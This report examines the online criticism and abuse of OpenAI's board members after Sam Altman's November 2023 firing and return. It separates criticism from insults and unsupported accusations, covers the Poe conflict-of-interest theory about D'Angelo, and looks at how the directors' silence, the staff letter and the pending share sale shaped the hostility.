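# Online abuse of OpenAI board members after the November 2023 leadership crisis

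## The firing of Sam Altman and the directors who voted for it

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, removed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Directors Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever voted to remove him. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, investors took Altman's side, and by 22 November he had his job back. Three of the four directors lost their seats. During those five days and afterwards, people attacked the directors online, especially Toner and McCauley. Some of the attacks were fair criticism of a decision that had thrown a large company into chaos, some were insults, and some were claims of foreign allegiance for which nobody produced evidence.

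### A nonprofit in charge of a business

The structure OpenAI's founders had built allowed four people to dismiss the head of a company that investors valued at about $80 billion. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at all kinds of tasks, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders needed billions of dollars for computing power and wanted to raise it without giving investors control. As a compromise, OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, which for the first round was 100 times the money they put in. Anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit.

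The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Everyone who invested or worked there signed an agreement that the company's duty to OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles, came first, even if they lost some or all of their financial stake as a result. The paperwork highlighted this in a large purple box at the start. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake at any one time, and only directors without one could vote where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. Not For Private Gain, a campaign over OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes the company's operating agreement, under which duties to the mission and the Charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

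Microsoft, by far OpenAI's biggest backer, had no vote on Altman's firing. By 2024 it had invested more than $13 billion in exchange for a capped share of future profits, but The Fletcher School at Tufts University notes that it got no seat on the nonprofit board.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, explained the duties of nonprofit directors to a jury in May 2026, according to Piedmont Exedra, a Californian local news site. A nonprofit has no owners, and its directors owe it care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission. They oversee the officers but don't manage the organisation themselves, and if they decide that a chief executive is not advancing the mission, they may properly dismiss him. Schizer was a paid witness for one side, but this part of his testimony is ordinary nonprofit law.

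Much of what outsiders now know about the firing also comes from the trial at which he spoke. Elon Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI's board in 2018, had sued Altman and the company, accusing them of abandoning the charitable mission, and his lawyers played video depositions by Toner and McCauley. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courthouse. The suit was about the charity and its assets, so the verdict did not decide whether the board had been right to remove Altman.

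Under OpenAI's bylaws, a majority of the board could remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. The investor Reid Hoffman, the former congressman Will Hurd, and Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's companies, had left the board earlier in 2023. Six directors remained in November. Two were Altman and Greg Brockman, who was both OpenAI's president and the board's chairman, and the other four formed a majority.

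This arrangement changed in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit still appoints the directors of the business, but it now holds a 26% stake in ordinary stock, alongside Microsoft and the other investors.

### The four directors

Helen Toner was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank. She joined the board in late 2021, when Holden Karnofsky, who was stepping down as a director, invited her to replace him. Both had ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning. Part of the movement prioritises catastrophic risks from AI. Toner encountered EA as a student in Melbourne and later worked for two organisations that Karnofsky co-founded: GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that also funded the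 founding of her think tank. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*, she testified that catastrophic risks from AI took up the largest part of her work there.

Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur and AI educator, joined the board in November 2018. She told the court that she was "cautiously optimistic" about the nonprofit structure at the time because she believed it was designed to withstand pressure from investors. By 2023, she said, she doubted that the board was really overseeing the business, just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

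Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive, ran the question-and-answer website Quora when the board fired Altman. He was on OpenAI's board by March 2019 and had no job at the company. He is the only one of the four directors who kept his seat, and he still holds it.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, was the insider among the directors who voted for the firing. The day after it, Mollman (2023), in *Who is Ilya Sutskever*, described him to Fortune's readers as worried about "AI superintelligence going rogue", meaning systems far more capable than people escaping human control. Safety was part of OpenAI's stated purpose from the start, so he did not need an outside movement to interest him in it.

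### Before the vote

Sutskever did more than anyone to initiate Altman's removal. In an October 2025 deposition, he said that the independent directors (Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo) had asked him for supporting material, and that the request most likely came from D'Angelo. He sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions disappear. He confirmed at the trial that the memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting his executives against one another (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, Associated Press).

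Toner and McCauley gave compatible accounts. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause", which concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. One of her examples was GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. She testified that it was released without a review by the Deployment Safety Board, a panel OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to check risky models before release, and that Altman had told the directors it did not need a review. McCauley said the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman told it. Altman rejected these accounts on the witness stand and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

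Three directors agreeing under oath is decent evidence of why they voted as they did, but weaker evidence that every charge was true. Sutskever conceded in his deposition that most or all of his screenshots came from one colleague, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked several of the stories with the people they concerned. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety panel. He also called the process "rushed" and attributed this to the board's inexperience.

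Relations on the board were already poor. In October 2023, Toner had co-written a paper that mentioned criticism of OpenAI's safety record. Altman told her the paper worried him because the U.S. Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Sutskever thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish it, and he testified that at one point he had supported removing her from the board. A few weeks after the paper came out, he and Toner both voted to fire Altman.

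### 17 to 22 November 2023

On Friday 17 November, the directors told Altman on a video call that he was fired, and they published their decision soon afterwards. OpenAI (2023) announced that a "deliberative review process" had found that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chairmanship but was to keep his job; Fortune (2023) reported that he quit within hours and posted his resignation note on X.

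On Saturday 18 November, investors and employees campaigned publicly and privately for Altman's return, and the board began to discuss it with him.

On Sunday 19 November, the talks stalled, in part because Altman and others wanted the existing directors to resign, according to InvestmentNews' *Sam Altman to return as CEO at OpenAI*. The board instead appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming service Twitch, as OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

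On Monday 20 November, Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who wished to follow them. Employees then sent the board an open letter saying they would consider leaving for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman, appointed two new lead independent directors, and all resigned. The number of signatures rose through the day. The usual figure is 745 of about 770 employees, or 97%, but The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put it at 747 by the evening.

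The signers told the directors that "you are incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and that they could not work for people who lacked "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* shows that they also complained that the company's executives had worked around the clock for an agreed solution, but that the board had replaced Murati within two days of its first decision.

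The employees' most damaging charge was that the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduced the passage. Sutskever later attributed a remark of this kind to Toner. It is a defensible reading of OpenAI's founding documents, because the directors' duty was to the mission and the company was only a means to it, but it was a disastrous thing to tell executives who were trying to save their company. Sutskever said that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which it would be true, but that these were not such circumstances.

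Sutskever signed the letter himself. In a public post that Monday, he wrote, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," and added that he had never meant to harm OpenAI (Fortune, 2023). At the trial he said he had changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed. He did not withdraw what he had written about Altman. His switch left Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo holding out.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return, which most accounts date to the 22nd. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, would chair a new initial board whose other members were Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, and D'Angelo. All three were men, which soon drew comment. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but did not at first regain their board seats.

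PBS reported that the old board had still not given specific reasons for the firing when the deal for Altman's return was reached. The directors may have had legal grounds for caution, but for five days their silence left people with only one vague phrase to explain why Altman had gone, so they speculated.

In his message to staff on his return, which OpenAI published, Altman wrote warmly of Sutskever and said he harboured "zero ill will" towards him. Sutskever was still at the company the following March. That month the law firm WilmerHale finished the inquiry that Altman had accepted as part of the deal. The firm found that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board with three new directors (listed in Fortune, 2024).

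The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not prevent his return. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey in the Harvard Law Review, attributes his return to two groups with no vote on the board: Microsoft, which supplied money and computing power, and an irreplaceable workforce.

### Criticism and abuse

The staff letter is extremely harsh for a professional document, but it is still criticism, because it objects to what the directors did or how they did it. Abuse means insulting or threatening a person, exposing their private details, or making damaging claims about them without evidence.

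Two posts invented for this report show the difference between harsh criticism and abuse. The first reads, "Four amateurs sacked the most successful boss in tech, had no plan for Monday and won't tell anyone why. None of them should ever sit on a board again." This is rude and possibly unfair, but it criticizes a decision and how the directors carried it out, and a reader can check it against events. The second claims without evidence that one of the directors secretly works for a foreign government, and asks followers to find out where that director lives. This would be abuse even if the firing had been a terrible decision.

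Claims about motive are harder to classify as criticism or abuse. There was a real dispute over what motivated the directors, and arguing from Toner's career that effective altruism shaped her vote is criticism, even if the argument is weak. It is abuse to assert without evidence that someone secretly paid the directors.

The directors' power makes the distinction between criticism and abuse more important. They had put at risk the jobs of 770 people and a share sale from which many of those people expected to profit, and no shareholder could overrule them. People who use power on that scale owe an explanation and should expect anger when they do not give one. Counting every hostile post as abuse would shield them from accountability that any other board would face. But their power was to vote on OpenAI's affairs, which entitled the public to their reasons and not to their home addresses.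 Toner and McCauley held that power only until the deal of 21 November, so people who kept attacking them after that were targeting two people who no longer had any say in the company.

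## What was said about the directors and how much of it was abuse

Most of the surviving hostile remarks from the days around Altman's firing are criticism, some of it very rude. A few are insults or damaging claims made without evidence, and those with a known author are nearly all about Toner. No known public record shows anyone threatening the four directors or publishing their home addresses or other private details. Nobody appears to have counted the posts, so statements about how much abuse there was are based on impressions and a few examples.

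### Criticism of how the board acted

The employees who signed the letter of 20 November accused the directors of incompetence. They also wrote that the company's leaders had asked many times for specific facts, but the board had "never provided any written evidence". They accused the directors of "negotiating in bad faith" as well, as Fung reported for CNN.

The complaint about evidence was probably fair for most of the staff, since hundreds of those who signed the letter had no way of knowing about Sutskever's 52-page memo to the board. Know Your Meme's *Firing of Sam Altman from OpenAI*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of internet jokes, reproduces the letter with its first twelve signatures. Murati, who had supplied most of the memo's screenshots, is listed first. Sutskever is listed twelfth, so he joined the complaint that the board had shown nobody any written evidence, even though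 he had written the memo.

The charge of bad faith is harder to check. The directors discussed Altman's return with him the same weekend they looked for his replacement. Staff took this as a sign that the talks were a sham, but a board that expected the talks to fail would also have needed a replacement.

The directors defended themselves once during the weekend, in a memo to staff on Sunday night that all four signed. They wrote that Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company. The memo was blunter than Friday's announcement but still gave no examples.

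Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who shared Toner's worries about AI. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, a commenter in the thread *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* called the board's behaviour "grossly unprofessional" and its announcement "borderline defamatory". After a company executive told staff that the firing was not a response to malfeasance, someone wrote that the directors had "taken a shot without any ammunition". Someone also drew a comparison to Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and prominent EA donor whom a jury had convicted of fraud earlier that month. Others replied that nobody yet knew enough to judge, and that the directors' duty was to the mission, not the company's valuation.

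The word "defamatory" seems less justified now, given what three of the directors have since said under oath about Altman's honesty. Comparing the directors to Bankman-Fried was unfair if it implied they were dishonest, since he stole money and they did not. But the commenter was complaining that people from the movement had again used power over billions of dollars irresponsibly, which is criticism of a decision.

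The criticism of the directors that has held up best is that they communicated badly. Soon after Altman's return, *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet*, in the technology newsletter Platformer, summarized the conventional wisdom that the board had overplayed its hand, explained itself terribly and disqualified itself from running such an important company. Platformer basically agreed, and thought that the directors' silence had doomed them whatever their reasons were. Later reporting is more favorable to the directors' reasons, but not to how they explained themselves. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the journalist Keach Hagey's 2025 book *The Optimist*, describes a board that had come to distrust Altman but could not persuade executives and employees that he had to go.

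Many people called the firing a coup. At a staff meeting on the day of the firing, at least two employees asked Sutskever whether it was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover", and he defended the firing as necessary to protect OpenAI's mission. McCauley testified in 2026 that she and other directors had heard second-hand that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them "There's been an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of OpenAI, writes in *Not consistently candid* that the technology journalist Kara Swisher also presented the firing as a palace coup by a disastrous board, and kept this up for days. Marcus was arguing with her about it at the time and is not a neutral witness.

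"Coup" is a reasonable word for the secrecy and speed of Altman's firing. It is wrong if it means that the directors had no authority to fire him, because the bylaws gave them that authority.

### Ridicule of their competence

Six months later, Fortune (2024) recalled that the board's vague announcement had created the impression that "a bunch of clumsy amateurs" had wronged Altman for no good reason. The staff had said much the same in more formal language.

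"Amateurs" is a poor description of the directors' careers. D'Angelo had been Facebook's chief technology officer and had then run Quora for years. Sutskever was one of the best-known researchers in AI. McCauley had been on OpenAI's board for five years, longer than most of the staff had worked there.

Toner, who was 31, was the easiest to portray as unqualified. In *Helen Toner*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, she said she had begun working on AI policy around 2016, when few people did. She thought OpenAI wanted her for that experience, for her knowledge of China and national security, and because she had taken artificial general intelligence seriously for years before it was fashionable. The host, Nathan Labenz, added that by 2021 OpenAI had $1 billion from Microsoft and could have chosen from many talented candidates.

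This is her own explanation, given to a sympathetic interviewer, and it leaves out her ties to Karnofsky, who had invited her. But she did work in AI policy for years, which is relevant experience for a board whose job was to put the mission first.

The directors' credentials did not include experience in removing the head of a company with 770 employees and a powerful backer, so the critics had a point about inexperience. Sutskever also blamed the board's inexperience for the rushed process. The board had lost people who might have helped. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* argued that the board had always mixed public-benefit and corporate interests, but that by the time of the firing it had arguably tilted away from the corporate side, after Reid Hoffman left in March 2023. An experienced corporate director would probably have asked before the firing how Microsoft and the staff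 would respond.

Some writers insulted the directors instead of arguing with them. Pirate Wires is a combative technology publication run by Mike Solana. Its article *OpenAI, the Complete Story* calls Toner the "decel queen of darkness" and, with an expletive, a crazy person. "Decel", short for "decelerationist", is a term of contempt for people who want to slow AI down. The article also describes the firing as a "corporate assassination" that she helped coordinate.

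A writer could make a severe case against Toner from her paper and her reported remark about letting the company be destroyed. But Solana exaggerated the paper into a public attack on the company, and neither fact supports a remark about her sanity. As for "decel", Toner wrote on X after leaving the board that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". Readers may doubt this, but the insult is not evidence against it.

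Under the definition used here, calling a named person crazy is abuse, though it is mild and public figures face it every day. The suggestion that Toner served a foreign power was more serious. Geoff Lewis, an OpenAI investor, raised it on CNBC on 27 November without offering any evidence, and none has appeared since.

### D'Angelo and Poe

The main accusation against D'Angelo was that he had voted to fire Altman to protect Poe, an app run by his company, Quora. Poe let people use chatbots from several AI companies and build their own versions, and Quora had recently begun to share revenue with people who built them. On 6 November 2023, eleven days before the vote, Altman announced custom GPTs, which let ChatGPT users build their own versions too, along with plans for a store and revenue sharing.

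On 20 November, Scott Stevenson, a user of X, wrote that it was "looking increasingly likely" that D'Angelo had been the driving force, upset that custom GPTs had ruined his launch. The post had 531,100 views when Know Your Meme recorded it. A post on Reddit's forum about the technological singularity made the same connection in angrier language, asking how a "direct competitor" could sit on the board and whether this was legal. It had a score of 355 and 142 comments. The poster admitted to having "no idea" about the other two independent directors, Toner and McCauley, but would not have been surprised if they had similar conflicts. Marcus calls the theory about D'Angelo "wildly popular" on X but gives no count.

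D'Angelo had a potential conflict of interest, because a director with a competing product has a reason to want OpenAI's version to fail. Outsiders were right to ask how the board dealt with it. It would have been a serious failing if he had hidden the conflict or sat in on decisions about rival products.

Altman contradicted this claim, though he had more reason than anyone to make it. In a post on X on 29 November (the 30th in Europe), Altman (2023) wrote that D'Angelo had always been very clear with him and the board about the potential conflict, had recused himself when appropriate, and had offered to leave the board if the others ever thought it necessary. He added that Quora was a large customer of OpenAI and that OpenAI had found it useful to have a customer on the board.

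The theory is further weakened by Poe's dependence on other companies' models, including OpenAI's. The Reddit poster thought that D'Angelo had "nothing to gain from a successful OpenAI but everything to lose", but Poe resold access to OpenAI's chatbots, so wrecking the company was unlikely to help it.

Altman also had reasons to speak well of D'Angelo. He had just agreed to work under a three-man board that included him, and he was trying to calm things down. In the same series of posts he thanked Toner and McCauley for their contributions, which may or may not have been sincere. But he didn't have to mention Poe, and he chose to give a specific account of D'Angelo's conduct that other people at the company could have contradicted.

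Stevenson's argument also rested on a faulty premise. Sutskever had publicly regretted the firing that morning, so Stevenson reasoned that he must have "held his opinion that loosely" and that someone else must have been behind it. Sutskever later testified that he had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year before the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He regretted the consequences of the firing but had not changed his mind about Altman.

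None of this proves that D'Angelo never considered Poe. He had probably asked for Sutskever's memo, and the majority needed his vote. But it equally needed the votes of the other three directors, who had no chatbot to protect. The evidence supports the claim that D'Angelo had a conflict of interest, which he had disclosed, but not the claim that it caused the firing.

Most of what people wrote about Poe was criticism rather than abuse, even where it was wrong. Stevenson hedged his accusation and asked the new chief executive to repair the damage "if this is what happened". Altman's correction probably reached fewer people than the theory did. In an archived copy of the thread, it had about 1,400 likes, compared with 11,700 for the opening post, which announced his return, though opening posts usually get the most likes.

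### Sutskever

Sutskever's own staff questioned him angrily, and more closely than anyone did in public, but outsiders also had theories about his character. On 20 November, Fortune (2023) remarked on his "penchant for cult-like behavior" while discussing whether he belonged to the EA movement. The remark is a jibe about his personality and has no bearing on whether he had grounds for his vote.

The accusations changed after Sutskever publicly expressed regret, and some people now treated him as someone others had manipulated. His post had 24.8 million views by the time Know Your Meme recorded it, almost fifty times as many as Stevenson's. The Reddit post's author supposed that the independent directors had only needed to "convince" him to get their majority. We now know that Sutskever wrote the case against Altman himself, so this account understated his role and made the other directors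 look more scheming than they were.

Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum were mostly baffled. One asked how anybody could reconcile Ilya Sutskever's signature on the staff letter with the claim that the board had good reasons. Sutskever did not answer that question in public for almost two years.

### Threats, private details and the directors' own accounts

There is no documented threat of violence against Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo or Sutskever over the firing, and no documented case of doxxing, the publication of someone's private details to expose them to harassment. Either may still have occurred, since people who receive threats often report them only to the police or their employer, sometimes on advice, because publicity can bring more. But without evidence of a death threat, it would be wrong to say that the directors faced them.

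In the directors' own accounts, the closest thing to a threat came from a lawyer for OpenAI. Toner told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the lawyer had warned her that the firing might bring the company down, and that she would be in breach of her legal duties if she did not resign at once. Robison (2023) reports in *One of the two female OpenAI board members...* that she called this an intimidation tactic. Al-Sibai, in *Fire Squad*, quotes her account of the lawyer's claim that "it would be illegal for us not to resign immediately".

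The company's lawyer pressed Toner aggressively during a negotiation, and the legal argument was doubtful because the directors' first duty was to the nonprofit's mission. But that is different from strangers threatening her online. Robison mentions the online hostility separately and only in passing, writing that Toner had quickly acquired a "less-than-flattering rap".

In the 2025 podcast, she explained that she says so little because she still has duties of confidentiality as a former director, lawyers could compare her statements for small inconsistencies, and a fuller account would involve people unnecessarily. She added that there was no "big deep dark secret". These comments were about the board's decision. Labenz called the endless questions about OpenAI her cross to bear, but she did not describe messages from the public or their effect on her.

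McCauley has said even less. Her 2026 video testimony concerned Altman's conduct and the board's oversight. The Mendocino Voice's reporter thought she seemed nervous and noted that her testimony was halting at times, but many people are nervous in depositions, and connecting this with abuse she had received two and a half years earlier would be a guess. Sutskever has talked about his reasons and his regret, and D'Angelo has published no account of how the reaction affected him.

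### How much there was

On 28 November 2023, Business Insider's *Bedrock exec questions, without evidence...* stated that Toner and McCauley had "faced intense social media backlash" after Altman's departure. The article gives no example posts, figures or source for this claim. It is about Lewis's remark on television and mentions the backlash near the end as background. The phrase is a journalist's impression, which may well be accurate but is not a measurement of the backlash.

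Other people following events had a similar impression. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote of "an enormous backlash online", at first against OpenAI for firing Altman and then against effective altruists and "decelerationist" types. In *OpenAI #12*, a later reassessment, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls a "highly hostile information environment" in which the two sides fought largely over the public story. These witnesses sympathized with the board or the movement, so they may have noticed attacks more than support. They also described hostility to the board or to a whole movement, not specifically messages to Toner and McCauley.

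No published study seems to have counted or classified the posts. The available figures are view counts for individual posts. X displayed Stevenson's post 531,100 times, but that figure doesn't show how many people agreed with it or wrote something similar. A thousand hostile replies could come from a thousand people or from fifty persistent ones, and the recipient would experience these quite differently.

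The surviving examples are also a poor sample. Meyer (2023) observed in Fortune at the time that the saga was largely playing out on X, where anyone can delete a post or lock an account. Know Your Meme's editors collected what was popular or funny, and they last updated their entry on the day Altman returned, five days before Lewis went on CNBC. The six memes in its section on online reactions are about Altman, Microsoft and the general confusion, and none names any of the four directors. Such a collection would be expected to miss a nasty reply that few people saw, even if the person it targeted noticed it.

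A proper count would need to start with all public posts that mentioned any of the four directors between, say, 17 November and the end of December 2023. Researchers would draw a random sample for each director, and at least two people would independently sort the posts into criticism, insults, unsupported accusations, threats and private details, then check how often they agreed. They would need to report the number of separate authors as well as the number of posts. The count would still miss deleted posts, emails and direct messages, the last two of which only the directors could disclose.

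## How the hostility started and spread

The hostility began as soon as the board announced Sam Altman's firing on Friday 17 November 2023, because the directors said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but did not say what he had concealed. Their post immediately set off a "laundry list of conspiracy theories" on X, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026), an article on the technology site The Verge. Over the next few days Altman, Microsoft, investors and most of the staff pushed for his return and gave the public their own accounts of what the board had done. Texts and emails released since then show that some of these people worked together to get Altman back, but no known public document shows anyone organising abuse of the directors.

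### Why the board said so little

On Friday, almost nobody outside the board could have explained the decision. Toner testified that the directors had not consulted Microsoft or any other investor or customer, and that Altman and Brockman had not had a chance to give their side (Field and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Even Shivon Zilis, who had sat on the board until earlier that year, texted Altman that she had "no idea what's going on".

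The secrecy was deliberate. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had used disappearing email because he worried the memos would leak. But the secrecy also meant that the people reporters would naturally call first learned of the decision only when the news broke, and most of them had reasons to oppose it.

Fear of lawsuits probably kept the directors quiet afterwards. Directors who publicly call an executive a liar risk a defamation suit, and anything they say in a hurry can become evidence. Altman was thinking about litigation too, and texted Murati on the Sunday night that he didn't know what to do if the directors were "ramped up for crazy lawsuits against me". But legal caution doesn't fully explain Friday's wording, because the directors' memo to staff two days later was more specific, and they could presumably have said that much at the start.

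Their more awkward problem was that they could hardly give their best examples without exposing Murati, whom they had just made interim chief executive. Most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from her. The directors seem to have hoped that she would speak up. Toner said that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner also testified that Murati was "totally uninterested in telling her team" how much her conversations with the board had contributed to the firing.

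Murati instead told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that she was "not putting [her] name on this". Field takes "this" to mean the board's Sunday statement. The next day, Murati's name was first on the employees' letter.

In a video deposition that lawyers played at the 2026 trial, Murati stood by her complaints about Altman but described them as "completely management related". She also said that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", and that the board had not followed a process people could trust or been transparent about the firing (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). These views are consistent, since a person can have serious complaints about a boss and still think that sacking him overnight was a mistake. But her position left the directors with a case they could not easily make in public, and a principal witness who was campaigning for the other side.

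The directors' silence continued after the crisis ended. Toner gave her first interview about the firing on 7 December, twenty days after it. Robison reports that Toner attributed the firing to a lack of trust and said it was not about AI safety, but would not describe specific incidents. The WilmerHale review could have given the public a fuller explanation in March 2024. Zilis testified that the firm's failure to tell the public what really happened troubled her more than anything else, including the departure of the directors who had voted for the firing.

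If readers had known in November that OpenAI's chief scientist had written a 52-page case against Altman, they would have had much less reason to guess at the directors' secret motives. Even with a better announcement, some people would still have insulted the directors.

### The share sale

The firing also threatened to cost employees a lot of money. OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded, so staff who owned some could usually sell them only when the company arranged for an investor to buy them, which is called a tender offer. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was leading one at the time, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The offer was due to end at the beginning of December, according to Fortune's *A breakdown of the OpenAI “boardroom coup” that ousted CEO Sam Altman* (2023).

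Buyers had committed up to $1 billion at more than three times OpenAI's valuation eight months earlier, according to the Ben's Bites newsletter item *Open AI share sale will continue*. If the 770 or so employees had sold all of the $1 billion in shares, they would have averaged about $1.3 million each. The real average must have been lower, because former employees and other shareholders could sell too. Long-serving staff also presumably owned much more than recent recruits. Even so, for many people this was probably the largest sum they had ever expected to receive.

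OpenAI's planned share sale was in doubt by Saturday. In *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*, Clark, Holmes and Victor reported for The Information that three former employees who had planned to sell no longer expected the deal to go through, or expected a lower price if it did. Reuters summarised the story in *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023), and by Sunday The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, had the Reuters article on its website. After Altman returned, the sale was on again and due to close in December.

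Even without threats from Thrive, employees could see that Altman's removal put the sale of their shares at risk. Thrive had agreed to a price for a company that Altman ran, and any buyer would have reconsidered when he and several senior colleagues left. The sale gave employees a reason to want the decision reversed, not just explained. It may also have made the directors look careless with other people's money, since OpenAI's rules barred most of them from owning a stake in the company.

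Money doesn't explain everything the staff did. They threatened to leave for Microsoft, which would have left very little for Thrive to buy. An employee who cared only about the sale might have made that threat as a bluff, but would not have wanted to carry it out. Sutskever, who owned shares, testified that on the Saturday after the firing he was not worried about losing them. His lawyer told him not to say how much they were worth.

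Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, had a different reason for signing the employees' letter. She told the jury in 2026 that she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety, and that Altman's return seemed the best way to keep OpenAI from disintegrating. But she was unhappy with the outcome and, Piedmont Exedra reports, concerned that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. An employee could therefore sign the letter to bring Altman back without despising the people who had removed him.

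### The campaign for Altman's return

Altman got his job back partly by appealing directly to investors, according to Ronan Farrow, who interviewed more than a hundred people with Andrew Marantz for a 2026 New Yorker article about Altman. In *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, an episode of the magazine's radio programme from WNYC Studios, Farrow says Altman told investors that the board had fired him over a "vaporous thing", which is Farrow's paraphrase. Farrow does not defend Altman, but he also blames the directors for making this easy. He says the old board did not handle itself well strategically and "there was not a lot of transparency".

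Employees campaigned on X for Altman's reinstatement. Hundreds posted hearts, and many posted the sentence "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Executives and leaders of other AI companies added statements of support. Neither the hearts nor the slogan attacked anyone, but they let outsiders watch support for Altman grow by the hour. The slogan also implied a conflict between the directors and everyone who worked at OpenAI. The directors had no comparable group to post on their behalf.

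A public campaign like this also puts pressure on people who have doubts. By Monday evening, only about two dozen of the 770 employees had not signed the letter, and anyone at the company could have worked out who they were. Some late signers may have signed to avoid standing out, though the signatures alone are not enough to tell how many did. Reluctant signers could also have had a good reason to sign, as Campbell's testimony shows.

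The private messages show much closer coordination. Altman and Murati exchanged 78 texts in 14 hours between Sunday evening and Monday morning, the night the board replaced her as interim chief executive with Emmett Shear. Altman told her that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree on a "configuration", and that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it would not work. When Altman asked for news of the board's meeting, she replied, "Sam this is very bad." Two and a half years later, this exchange inspired many memes, according to Fortune (2026).

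In the same conversation, Altman asked whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter. Murati thought it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and did not want Altman's "hand on agi". Altman therefore knew about the letter and discussed its timing before the board received it, but this is not evidence that he wrote it or that the staff were insincere. He also asked what would make things better and offered to "just walk away if that helps", which makes it seem unlikely that he was bent on revenge that night.

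On Monday morning, Murati told Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that they were "close to having the board resign" because Sutskever had signed "our petition". She then asked Nadella to publicly support the OpenAI team so that researchers would not leave for Google DeepMind or Elon Musk.

Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, but its executives were also helping Altman, whom the board had just dismissed, choose the directors' replacements. GeekWire, a technology news site in Seattle, describes a group text in which Altman discussed candidates with Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business.

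The people sending these messages were coordinating to replace the board, and Microsoft deserves criticism for helping to choose directors for a nonprofit it did not control. But in the texts Field describes, nobody asks anyone to insult Toner or McCauley or to spread claims about them.

The company lawyer's warning to Toner about her legal duties could not have stirred up hostility online during the five days, because the public learned of it only when Toner described it in December. It was another form of pressure, though, because a director who breaches those duties can be sued. The warning may have frightened her, and may have made the directors more careful about what they said in public.

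### How two criticisms reached the public

The employees' complaint that the board was willing to let OpenAI be destroyed came from a remark Toner made in a private meeting. Sutskever testified in his deposition that executives told the directors OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He said Toner replied, in effect, that it would be consistent, and recalled that she had put it "even more directly than that".

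On Monday 20 November the remark appeared in the employees' letter, which attributed it to the whole board and left out what the executives had said to prompt it. By that evening news sites had reproduced the letter and nearly all the staff had signed it, though most of them cannot have been present when the remark was made. Robison reports that Toner defended the idea to the Wall Street Journal on 7 December, saying that even the destruction of the company might "align with the mission".

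The letter does not seem to have misquoted her. If anything, Sutskever remembered her being blunter. But the letter left out the executives' half of the exchange, in which they claimed that the mission required the board to take Altman back. She was rejecting that claim. Without it, the letter makes it seem that the directors announced, unprompted, that they did not mind wrecking the company. Someone who read only the letter could become very angry even though no one had lied.

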